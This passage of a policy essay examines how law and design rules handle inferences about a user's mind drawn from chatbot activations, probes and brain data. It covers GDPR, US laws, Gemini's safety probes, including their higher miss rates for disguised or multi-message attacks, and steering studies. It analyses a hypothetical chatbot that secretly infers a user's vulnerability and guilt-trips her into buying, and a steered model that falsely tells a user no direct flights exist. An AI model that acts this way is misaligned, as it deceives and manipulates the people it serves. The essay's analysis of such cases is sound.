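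It is also unclear whether these laws cover the headband's score or only its recording. California's law excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, but the headband's score is inferred from a neural source, so it seems to qualify as neural data. However, Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law as excluding data derived by an algorithm, such as a sleep score. On that reading, the company would have to follow the rules for neural data when handling the recording but not the anxiety score, which is the part an employer or insurer would want.

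Montana's law even more clearly doesn't cover chatbots, because the physical effects it excludes include motor activity, and typing is a motor activity.

More bills followed in 2026, with nine in six states in the first six weeks of the year (Cooley, 2026). One in Illinois would bar employers from using neural data in hiring and, with some exceptions, insurers from using them in underwriting. Bills in New York would add neural data to the information that data brokers must delete on request. Both states' bills exclude non-neural information, but Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) reports that some proposals elsewhere count information derived from behaviour as neural data. A law of that kind might cover the probe score, but only by treating information derived from an email as neural data.

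Vermont passed a second law, H.814, which recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy". Because the law names mental privacy separately, Alice's right might cover the probe as well as the headband, but the legislature removed the bill's enforceable rules before passing it. The law only states rights and instructs a state council to study the subject and report by 15 January 2027.

Congress has done less. In 2025 three Democratic senators proposed the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules. The study would also cover "other related data", including heart rate variability, eye movements, voice, facial expressions and sleep patterns. That scope is wider than the state laws, but the examples all come from wearables and other sensors. A mental-state score based on typed words would probably fall outside the study. Davis Wright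 Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) reported in May that the bill had not advanced and was unlikely to in an election year.

For now, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It applies regardless of where a score comes from. If the chatbot company had promised not to analyse users' moods, running the probe could be deceptive. But Section 5 gives Alice no right to see the score or make the company delete it, and a company that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception.

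States may develop a more uniform approach themselves. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws that state legislatures can adopt, lists a committee on "Mental Privacy, Cognitive Biometrics, and Neural Data" in *Study Committees*. The committee's title is broad enough to include inferences from chats, but a study committee only recommends whether the commission should start drafting.

### The UNESCO Recommendation

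UNESCO's 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology covers more kinds of data than any of these laws. Under paragraph 17, governments should apply the same ethical principles to neural data, indirect neural data and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. Under paragraph 85, they should consider treating all three as sensitive personal data. Paragraph 86 adds safeguards, such as requiring explicit consent or another legal basis before a company shares the data. Paragraphs 85 and 86 also address targeted advertising without consent and companies that require such data in return for a service.

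Paragraph 83 recommends regulation in tiers according to risk, so a government could follow the Recommendation and still regulate brain implants more strictly than chatbots. As Horiuchi points out, the text doesn't specify the tiers or who should have which duties.

Its wording seems to cover the probe score, because Alice's messages are non-neural data that allow an inference about her mood. The drafters may have been thinking of measurements of the body instead, since a brochure from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. But the brochure includes these because they raise similar ethical and human rights issues to neural data, and that reason applies to chats too.

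The Recommendation might even cover the unread activations, since it refers to data that *allow* inferences, whether or not anyone has drawn them. But almost any long piece of personal writing allows inferences about the writer's mind, so a government that followed the wording literally would have to treat most private correspondence as sensitive.

The Recommendation is not legally binding. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests it could become a starting point for legislation, or regulators could cite it as persuasive authority when enforcing existing privacy laws. Until one of these happens, it gives Alice no rights she can enforce against the headband company or the chatbot company.

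### Inferences under general privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data from any source. Both of Alice's scores are personal data if the companies can link them to her. Both also come from *profiling*, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts things about a person. The companies need a legal basis for the profiling, must tell Alice about it and must normally give her a copy of the data if she asks.

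Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data, including data about health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company may process these only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Mental states are not a special category, so the stricter rules apply to Alice's scores only if the scores reveal information that falls into one of the special categories.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly. In a 2022 case, *OT*, a Lithuanian law required the authorities to publish information about certain people's private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that the stricter rules applied because the name could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation.

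*Meta Platforms* (2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data about people's visits to other websites. The court held that the stricter rules can apply regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

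Under these rulings, if a company labels Alice as having an anxiety disorder, the label is health data even if it is wrong or only probable. This is true whether the label comes from her brain signals or her email. The label "worried about asking for leave" is probably not health data, since most people worry about such things without being ill. A bare score of 0.9 for "anxious" is somewhere in between, and its status may depend on how the company describes and uses it.

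Many other inferences about the mind get only ordinary protection. The GDPR gives special protection to political opinions, such as Alice's support for the opposition, but not to inferences that she distrusts her manager or is easily persuaded, although either could do her as much harm.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes *solely* by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An employer might try to avoid this restriction by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends. Under guidance endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities, such token review isn't enough, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to reach a different decision.

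The company that supplies the score may also be responsible. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated the probability that people would repay loans, but lenders made the final decisions. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that sold Alice's anxiety score to an employer could come under Article 22 if the employer relied heavily on it to reject her. Article 22 is much less likely to apply if the chatbot only makes her email more apologetic.

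California's general privacy law is more explicit about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a business uses to create a profile reflecting a consumer's "psychological trends", attitudes or intelligence, among other things. The probe score can therefore be personal information even though the state's rules on neural data exclude it. But the company could argue that it had not created a profile if it used the score once to adjust a draft and then discarded it.

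In 2022 California's attorney general advised that consumers' right to know what a business has collected *about* them includes inferences the business has generated itself. The right to delete covered only information collected *from* the consumer. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that a new law, SB 923, extends the right to delete to information collected about the consumer. WilmerHale doesn't discuss inferences, but if "collected about" means the same in both rights, Californians have a good argument that they can now make a business delete an anxiety score it has inferred about them.

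Other states protect some inferences because of what they reveal. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that state privacy laws generally cover data revealing a mental health condition, as long as someone can link the data to a particular person or device. Colorado's privacy rules also apply to inferences that a company uses to indicate such a condition. As in Europe, these rules help Alice much more if the label is "anxiety disorder" than if it is "nervous today".

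### Inferring emotions at work

The EU and California have banned employers from using AI to infer emotions, but they treat text differently. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" mentions *biometric data*, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, but Horiuchi notes that the ban itself doesn't mention such data.

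In its guidelines, the European Commission reads the two provisions together as banning only the inference of emotions from biometric data. An employer may not infer anxiety from how Alice types, but it may analyse what she wrote. The ban therefore covers the headband score but not a probe score based on her words.

This reading could be challenged, because the guidelines are not binding and the Court of Justice has the final say. Legislators included the word "biometric" in the definition but not in the ban, and the omission may have been deliberate. However, the Act's preamble supports the guidelines' reading, because it justifies the ban partly by the risk that inferring emotions from biometric data will lead to discrimination. A court could reasonably accept either argument, so an employer that relies on the guidelines takes a risk.

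A text-based score can still fall under other parts of the Act. The Act classifies AI systems for evaluating job applicants or monitoring employees as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions.

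California's AB 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, covers text as well as neural data. It should take effect in January 2027, since most California laws take effect in the January after they pass. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use an AI surveillance tool on employees to infer anyone's "emotional state" or to collect neural data. A surveillance tool is any system that collects employees' data or communications other than through direct observation by a person. If Alice's employer gave its staff a chatbot and ran an anxiety probe on their conversations, it would very probably break this law.

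The law would be harder to apply if Alice used her own chatbot account at home and the employer bought her score from the company. She could argue that the employer was using the company's system to collect data about her. The employer could answer that it had bought information and never used the tool.

The law's protections are also narrow. The final version bans only inferences about emotional states, so it doesn't stop an employer from using a probe to find out which employees distrust management. Earlier versions of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have restricted inferences about religious beliefs and disability. Under another provision, the law doesn't prohibit surveillance tools used "to ensure safety". An employer might claim that this allows it to look for signs of distress in its drivers' messages.

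Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are mainly responsible for enforcement. Newsom also signed SB 947, which restricts employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss people.

A job applicant in Horiuchi's example, whom a program marked as emotionally unstable based on her old posts, could fall outside both bans and have to rely on other laws. The European Commission's guidelines extend the EU ban to job applicants, but exclude scores based on text. AB 1883 covers text, but applies only to a "person employed by an employer".

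### Are unread activations personal data?

If the activations the company saved are not personal data, privacy law does not stop it from keeping them indefinitely without telling Alice. The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The activations are therefore personal data only if they relate to Alice and the company can identify her.

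A company can easily identify a user from her activations if it stores them under her account number. Removing the number wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a company that still had the transcripts could regenerate the activations and look for a match. An outsider who obtained the activations without the transcripts or the account details would find it much harder to identify her.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that information isn't personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person it describes. This might help a research laboratory that receives activations without names, but it would make little difference to a chatbot company that holds Alice's account and transcripts.

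It is harder to say whether the activations *relate* to her. In *Nowak* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant asked to see his marked exam script. The Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect, the Court said, and personal data can include opinions and assessments. By the same reasoning, a model's estimate of its user might be personal data too.

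In an earlier case, *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal documents behind the decisions. The court held that the facts about them in those documents were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. A chatbot company could argue that activations are like the analysis because they are intermediate steps in producing a reply.

This argument seems weak. The activations are steps in processing Alice's message, but they also carry information about what she wrote, and the company may be able to recover some of it with a decoder. A company doesn't escape privacy law by compressing or encrypting a customer's file if it can still open it, and converting her message into activations seems no different. Alice also wrote that she had woken up with a fever. If the company can recover that detail from the saved activations, they contain health data, whether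 or not they also encode an estimate of her mood.

None of these rulings concerned the internal calculations of an AI system. In a 2024 opinion on a related question, the EU's data protection authorities said that developers can't assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that regulators should decide case by case. That opinion is about a model's weights. The case for treating activations as personal data is stronger, because they come from one person's conversation.

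California's law supports a similar conclusion. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output personal information. A saved set of activations is an abstract digital format, though not an AI system, and a decoder may be able to turn it into statements about Alice.

If the activations are personal data, the GDPR requires the company to have a legal basis for keeping them and to delete them when it no longer needs them. Alice could also ask for a copy. Even for a short message, the copy would contain millions of numbers, but the GDPR requires companies to provide information in an intelligible form. The company could explain in general terms what activations are and give her the transcript. It would have to run the probe to tell her what these particular activations indicate about her, and doing so would create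 the anxiety score she may have wanted to prevent.

The bans on inferring emotions are unlikely to apply to activations that nobody reads. AB 1883 concerns tools that an employer uses to recognise or infer emotions. If an office chatbot estimates Alice's mood while helping with an email, the employer is using the chatbot for help with the email. The ban might apply if the employer chose the chatbot because it adapts to employees' moods, since the employer would then be using the estimate even if no person saw it.

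| Instrument | Headband score | Probe score | Unread activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| State neural-data laws | Recording usually covered, score less certain | Not covered | Not covered |
| UNESCO Recommendation (not binding) | Covered | Covered by its wording | Arguably covered |
| GDPR | Covered, with stricter rules if it reveals health or another listed subject | The same | Probably covered if the company can identify Alice |
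| California's general privacy law | Covered | Covered if it is part of a profile | Arguably covered |
| AI Act's ban at work | Covered | Not covered, on the European Commission's reading | Probably not covered |
| California's AB 1883, at work | Covered | Covered if the employer uses a surveillance tool | Probably not covered |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Covered if the company acts unfairly or deceptively | The same | The same |

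The probe score is least protected when it describes a passing state or an attitude and nobody uses it in the workplace. Suppose the chatbot company labels Alice "afraid of her manager" and uses the label to choose advertisements for her. Under the GDPR, the label would probably count as ordinary personal data, and in most American states she would have little control over it. Only the nonbinding UNESCO Recommendation says governments should consider treating the underlying data as sensitive because of what they reveal about her mind.

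## Controls on probing, logging and acting on user representations

A label such as "afraid of her manager" gets little legal protection because most laws protect information based on its source or on whether it concerns one of a few sensitive subjects. Horiuchi proposes a source-neutral rule that would apply to an inference about the mind whether a system drew it from brain signals, text or behaviour. Lawmakers could add the rule to existing privacy, employment or consumer law without creating a new right.

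### When the rule applies

Horiuchi's rule has three conditions for a representation, such as a score, a label or a list of numbers. First, a technical system must have produced or substantially shaped it, or been set up to do so. Second, someone must present it as evidence about a person's mind, or treat it that way in practice. Third, it must be reasonably possible to link the representation to that person.

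Seven questions then determine how strictly to regulate the practice:

1. Do the three conditions hold?
2. Does the system act on the person automatically, in response to what it infers and without their consent, in a way that could override or redirect an important choice, their treatment or their body?
3. Is the inference, or its use, hidden from the person?
4. Does anyone use it for a major decision, such as one about a job, insurance or medical care?
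5. Would refusing cost the person something important that they can't get elsewhere?
6. Is there a reason for extra care, such as an implant, continuous monitoring or a user who is a child or ill?
7. Could an error foreseeably cause serious harm that is hard to undo?

If the answer to question 1 is no, the rule doesn't apply. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the practice falls under a *presumptive prohibition*, meaning it is illegal unless whoever wants an exception proves that it is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that nothing less restrictive would work.

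A combination of other answers can lead to the same prohibition. The inference must be hidden or hard to refuse and must concern a *core attribute*, such as mental health, political commitment, intention or a personality trait that reveals a vulnerability. Someone must also use it for a major decision or for *personalised manipulation*, which means exploiting an inferred weakness to impair the person's considered choice. All other cases fall into three tiers, each adding duties to the one before.

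| Tier | When it applies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No higher tier applies | Explain the inference and its uncertainty, limit its purpose, allow deletion, and don't share it by default |
| 2 | Yes to question 6 | Test accuracy across groups, get explicit and renewable permission, restrict access and retention, and offer correction |
| 3 | Yes to question 4, 5 or 7 | Validate the inference for its actual use, allow independent review, and let people contest or suspend it |

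### Four cases

The rule doesn't cover Alice's unread activations. They may be linked to her account, but nobody treats them as evidence about her mind, and Horiuchi says that a general technical ability to draw an inference isn't enough. If the company saves them to run an anxiety probe next month, duties such as giving notice and minimising data apply before the probe produces any score.

A chatbot is harder to classify when its activations encode an estimate that Alice is anxious and that estimate leads it to make her draft more apologetic. The rule covers a temporary state that guides an immediate action, but it excludes ordinary next-word prediction that carries no mental meaning about a person. A developer could therefore benefit from not investigating why its chatbot changes its tone. Horiuchi partly addresses this problem by considering how a system works in practice as well as how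 its developer describes it.

Suppose a safety probe scores each message for suicidal intent. The chatbot shows a helpline number when the score is high, and the company keeps no record. The rule applies because the score guides an action. Showing the helpline number is a generic safety alert, which Horiuchi exempts from question 2. But the probe monitors users continuously, so the practice is in Tier 2. If a high score led the company to call the police, a false alarm could do serious harm, and the practice would move to Tier 3.

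Tier 2 also requires explicit permission, which is a problem for safety probes because some people in crisis would refuse it, as would anyone planning an attack. Horiuchi allows exceptions when there is a specific legal basis and evidence that less intrusive means wouldn't work, so lawmakers would need to write one for safety monitoring.

The tier for a stored anxiety score depends on what the company does with it. One score from one chat, kept private and never used, would probably be in Tier 1. Storing scores from all of Alice's chats would be continuous monitoring, which is in Tier 2. If her employer used a score to decide on a promotion, Tier 3 would apply. If the employer did this secretly and treated the score as a sign of a mental health condition, the practice would be presumptively prohibited. A probe score may not distinguish such a condition from a passing worry, but secretly using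 a score for a passing worry would stay in Tier 3, because Horiuchi doesn't count momentary reactions as core attributes.

In the last case, a chatbot secretly infers that Alice gives in easily when she feels guilty, then makes her feel guilty to sell her a subscription. This is presumptively prohibited even if the subscription is cheap, because it combines a hidden inference, a revealing trait and manipulation. If the chatbot were selling her a large loan, it would probably also be prohibited under question 2. Horiuchi presents such cases as hypothetical and notes that the studies he cites don't show a chatbot carrying out the whole sequence.

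Nobody has tested whether these thresholds are in the right places. Horiuchi calls them provisional and accepts that evidence might eventually support two or four tiers. The company that controls a system would answer most of the questions about it, so it could choose favourable answers unless a regulator checked. A useful early test would be to give several regulators the same cases and see whether they chose the same tier.

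Horiuchi considers the most serious alternative to be a law that prohibits harmful uses but does not restrict inferences. Such a law would be simpler, and he would prefer it wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly. But he argues that a score can pass between organisations before anyone uses it to make a decision, and by then it may be too late to find out how the score arose or to correct it.

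### Probes in working systems

Companies can already run probes on live conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, its main language model. These probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The researchers' chosen probe had an overall error rate similar to that of a language model asked to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

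| Test | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe is much weaker when attackers spread out or disguise their requests. Kramár and colleagues got better results by relying on the probe only when its score was very high or very low and passing the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to a language model, although the margins of error were wide.

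They also had to choose the score that would trigger an alarm, and in doing so gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks. This is as much a policy decision as an engineering one, and a suicide-prevention service might weight the errors the other way. Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people at scale, since a rate of 0.7 per cent would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts.

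Smaller organisations can run probes too. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software that reads activations while a model is writing a reply. The operator uses a short configuration file to specify which layers and tokens to read and which probe to apply. A probe can run *inline*, where it can stop the reply, or *asynchronously*, where it runs alongside the model and only records its results.

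Khatri demonstrated the software by training a probe for toxic comments on GPT-2, a small, old model. Each training run took about four minutes on a laptop. The probe stopped the model's reply to an insult after one token. It classified only about 78 per cent of test comments correctly, so the demonstration shows only that the software works. The probes didn't measurably slow the model on the laptop, but Khatri hasn't tested this on the graphics processors that commercial services use. The software's support for high-volume serving is still experimental.

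Training a probe also takes little data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that tens to hundreds of labelled examples can be enough. Technical difficulty is no longer much of a safeguard, so limits on what companies probe for will have to come from rules.

### Limits on purposes and traits

A rule could require companies to state what each probe is for and use its output for nothing else. The rule works only if the stated purpose is narrow. Google's purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, is narrow enough for an outsider to check, but "improving the service" would permit almost anything.

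A rule could also prohibit probes for particular traits, such as mental health or political commitment, except for listed protective purposes. Companies might then use substitutes, such as a probe for "needs reassurance" instead of anxiety, so the rule would have to cover how a company uses a probe's output as well as how it labels the probe. The same limits should apply to language models that analyse the transcript for these traits.

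Some probes, such as the ones Google's researchers trained, only classify requests and don't infer the user's state of mind. A company should have to explain why it needs to probe for a user's state of mind when probing for the content of the conversation would be enough. Even with a content probe, the company is making an inference about the user if it treats a flag as proof of what they intended.

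Undercurrent's configuration files would help auditors because they specify which activations the operator reads, but they don't show what a probe called "engagement" has learned to detect. Auditors would also need the probe's training labels and test results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) offers a procedure for this, in which auditors establish what a probe is supposed to detect, and what evidence there is that it does so, before they compare alarm settings. In one published dataset, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, which makes good results on that test weaker evidence that a probe will work on new requests.

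### The conflict with safety

The best argument for letting companies probe conversations is that probes can protect users. Someone who asks about an overdose may need a careful answer immediately, and no company could employ enough staff to watch every chat. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* estimates that its probes use about a millionth as much compute as comparable language-model monitors. If the company doesn't keep a probe's score after the reply, the probe may also intrude less than a moderator who reads the conversation.

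However, the same study shows why a probe shouldn't be the only check. When set to flag 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would flag 43 of them and 99 low-stakes ones, so if employees read every flagged conversation, about 70 per cent of those they read would be low-stakes. The study recommends using probes as a first filter before a more thorough check. Making that check automatic where possible would expose fewer conversations to staff.

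A single word can also cause an error. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the posts its self-harm probes missed often used figurative language or referred to popular culture, so a person who hints at despair may get less help than someone who states it plainly.

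"Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes" warns that applying its method to users' vulnerabilities could make manipulation or surveillance easier. A helpline could use a score that identifies people in despair, but so could a predatory lender. The paper's results also suggest that a probe built for a good purpose could easily be repurposed for a harmful one, since adding just 32 labelled examples from a new setting noticeably improved performance there.

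A reasonable compromise would be to allow protective probes without each user's permission, but only if the company tells users about them, discards scores that don't lead to action and keeps all scores away from advertising and sales. Discarding every low score would reduce safety by making it harder for the company to learn whom the probe missed. The company could test the probe on conversations from volunteers instead, though people in crisis may be less likely to volunteer.

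### What a log keeps

Undercurrent sends the results of asynchronous probes to a *sink*, which is either a file or another computer on the network. The network version removes the user's prompt text by default. Both versions record the size and format of the activations but not their values, and operators can add filters to remove other details. The documentation discourages covert surveillance and the inference of sensitive traits, and advises operators to disclose their monitoring and keep results only as long as necessary.

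These defaults protect what Alice wrote better than what the probe inferred about her. After the prompt and activations are deleted, the log may still contain an anxiety score of 0.9 and a request number that the company can match to her account. Deleting the text also makes the score harder to challenge, because a reviewer can no longer check whether she was writing fiction or quoting her sister.

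Horiuchi suggests recording the conditions that produced an inference, which he calls *interactional provenance*. This would be better than keeping every prompt. For Alice's score, the log could include the probe's version, the kind of conversations it was trained on and the use it was tested for. A reviewer could then see, without reading Alice's email, that a probe tested on counselling chats had no established accuracy on work emails. If Alice wanted to challenge the score in more detail, she could choose to show the reviewer the conversation.

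Scores should have their own retention limits, since a company may otherwise delete a transcript but keep the scores derived from it. Access should also be limited by role. An engineer checking for false alarms needs scores but usually not names, and the advertising team needs neither. A record of who looked up which scores would let an auditor check that these limits are followed. Horiuchi also wants a works council, regulator or similar body to be able to examine patterns across a whole workforce, because an individual employee can't see whether a system marks women or night-shift workers as unstable more often than others.

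### Why deleting activations achieves little

Companies have little reason to store activations, since they can regenerate them from a saved message. At two bytes per number, the activations for a fifty-token message in Llama 3.1 8B take up about 13 megabytes, while the message itself takes a few hundred bytes.

A company that ran an old probe on Alice's saved message next year should get nearly the same score, even on a different computer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and tested them under different numerical settings, such as different levels of precision. The resulting noise in the activations for a fixed prompt was harmless to the probes. The company could also use a newer model that infers more from the same words.

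A promise to delete activations therefore does little to protect users if the company keeps the transcript. Deleting both prevents the company from drawing the inference again from that conversation, but it doesn't remove a score the company has already recorded. Even if the company deletes that score too, an employer that has received it will still have a copy.

Deleting activations matters more when the company doesn't keep the text. Some business customers pay for services that retain no prompts, and saved activations could undermine that arrangement because a decoder might recover part of what the user wrote. Deletion also matters if an outside laboratory has the activations but never received the transcript.

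Alice may want to keep her old chats, so the law can't rely on deletion alone and would also have to restrict new analysis of text the company legitimately holds. If she agreed to storage so she could reread her conversations, that agreement shouldn't allow the company to search them for signs of anxiety five years later. Outsiders would find this restriction harder to check than a deletion, which is another reason to require access records.

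### Helpful adaptation and unequal treatment

A chatbot's estimate of its user can improve a reply or make it worse. Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, and it suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. Listing cheaper flights first might have helped a user with little money, but the claim that there were no direct flights was false.

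A rough test is that an adaptation may change how the chatbot presents information but not what information the user can get. Explaining a loan in simpler words to a beginner passes, while leaving out the interest rate fails. An auditor can run this test systematically by asking the same question while using steering to change only the represented trait, then checking whether any group gets shorter, less accurate or more expensive advice. Some differences will be justified, as when a child and an adult ask about medicine doses.

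Manipulation can be harder to detect because a manipulative reply may be accurate, detailed and pleasant to read. Comparing replies might show that the chatbot mentions guilt more often to some users, but the auditor would also need to know whether the company had designed it to make sales or rewarded it for making them.

### Advertising and age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI shows advertisements to users of ChatGPT's Free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system that selects them uses the "context and intent" of the current conversation, among other signals. If a user has turned on personalised advertising, it can also use their wider activity, including past chats and memories. Users can turn this off, but they will still see advertisements based on the current chat.

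A system can select a mattress advertisement for someone who asks about mattresses without making an inference about their mind, and Horiuchi excludes personalisation based only on what users have expressed. "Intent" could mean only wanting a mattress. But the system would be making such an inference if it treated a user's messages as a sign that they were desperate enough to buy one today.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that advertisements don't influence the chatbot's answers and appear separately with a label. This separation is valuable because users can recognise a labelled advertisement much more easily than a sales pitch inside an answer. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as the number of clicks. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that in Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy requires consent for personalised advertising that uses earlier chats. For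 generic advertisements based on the current chat, the company relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent.

Advertisers can also choose some of the people they reach. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) reports that tests by the news site 404 Media found advertisers can upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers for OpenAI to match to users. A list must match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can target it. OpenAI says it usually deletes the uploaded files within 24 hours and doesn't reveal who matched. The minimum makes it harder to single out one person, but an advertiser could still upload a long list of people with something in common, such as customers of a debt adviser.

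Company policies can change quickly. OpenAI said during its initial test that advertisements couldn't appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. In August 2026, Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that the company had started to accept some advertisements for health and finance, and that its rules had changed four times since March. OpenAI could accept a health advertiser without placing its advertisements next to a conversation about depression, but users who relied on the rules in March would still have had to keep checking them. Outside researchers have begun to study who sees the advertisements, including Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

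OpenAI also estimates which users are under 18. It began rolling out this system in January 2026, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals such as how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active and what age the owner has stated. OpenAI gives extra protections to accounts that seem to belong to minors, and it showed them no advertisements during the initial advertising test.

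Age isn't a mental state, so Horiuchi's rule wouldn't cover this prediction, but the procedure for correcting it is a useful model for inferences the rule does cover. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that if a new prediction moves someone into the version for teenagers, they receive an email and can verify their age to reverse the change. The user learns about the inference, sees what it changed and can correct it. But an adult has to give the company more information to correct its mistake. The procedure would also be hard to copy for anxiety, since Alice has no document to prove that she isn't anxious.

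### Correcting the model's picture of the user

An engineer can try to correct a chatbot's wrong conclusion about a user by steering the model. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this in the conversations where users had stated their group and then mentioned things that people associate with another group. They steered the models with the probe's weights for the stated group.

By the end of these conversations, the steered models treated the stated group as the most likely one in more than 77 per cent of cases, and for many groups in all of them. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. The strength of the steering had to be right, because as the researchers increased it, the answers referred to the user's group more and more, until they contained nothing else. A woman who asks for a film recommendation may want the chatbot to stop assuming that she is a man,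 but she may not want a list of films for women.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to stop the models from guessing the user's group. In conversations where the user hadn't stated one, they steered the models towards the probe's "no information" class. This generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user. The probe's training examples for "no information" were short greetings that named no group, so its weights for that class may represent the style of those greetings rather than a lack of assumptions.

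Given these two results, a company using this method could offer a "treat me as a woman" setting, but it couldn't honestly offer a "don't make assumptions about my gender" setting. Users would have to disclose a trait to correct the chatbot's guess about it, so those who most want to keep the trait private would benefit least.

### A dashboard for users

Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a prototype that shows users what the probes detect. A panel beside the chat lists the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a percentage for the system's confidence. Each trait starts as "unknown", and the readings change as the conversation continues. The user can set a trait to 100 or 0 per cent and have the chatbot answer again.

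To check that these settings worked, the researchers wrote 30 questions per trait and generated two answers to each question, for contrasting groups such as older adults and adolescents. They then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. It did so correctly for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions when the answers were steered with the control probes, and for 80 to 93 per cent with the reading probes. The reading probes were slightly better at identifying traits, so the best probe for showing users a trait may not be the best one for changing it.

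The 19 volunteers in the user study each asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. They talked through what they were doing, filled in questionnaires after using the ordinary window and the version with controls, and gave an interview at the end.

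On a seven-point scale, participants' average rating was 6.11 for wanting to see the dashboard's user model and 6.00 for wanting to use its controls. Nearly half found biased answers, including one man who saw the chatbot shorten his Maldives trip from ten days to eight when he lowered his apparent socioeconomic status. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which she said made her sad.

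Five participants were uncomfortable that the chatbot inferred their demographics, and seven worried about privacy, some because companies might use the information for advertising. One of those who felt uneasy still said she would rather see and adjust the user model than have it hidden. The readings were less accurate for women (59 per cent over all turns) than for men (70 per cent), but the study included only 11 women and 8 men, so this difference may not hold in a larger sample.

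Most participants came from science or technology, and the study used only one chatbot. Participants didn't fill out questionnaires after using the version that had the panel but no controls, so the ratings can't show how much they valued seeing the readings compared with changing the answers. The study also didn't cover mental states, and people may be much less happy to see a chatbot estimate their loneliness than to correct it about their age.

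### Can a doubtful readout mislead?

Chen and colleagues didn't expect the dashboard to be fully accurate. They compare it to early car fuel gauges, which fluctuated wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel. A wrong reading can also be useful. When the dashboard showed one man as female, it helped explain why the chatbot was suggesting dresses.

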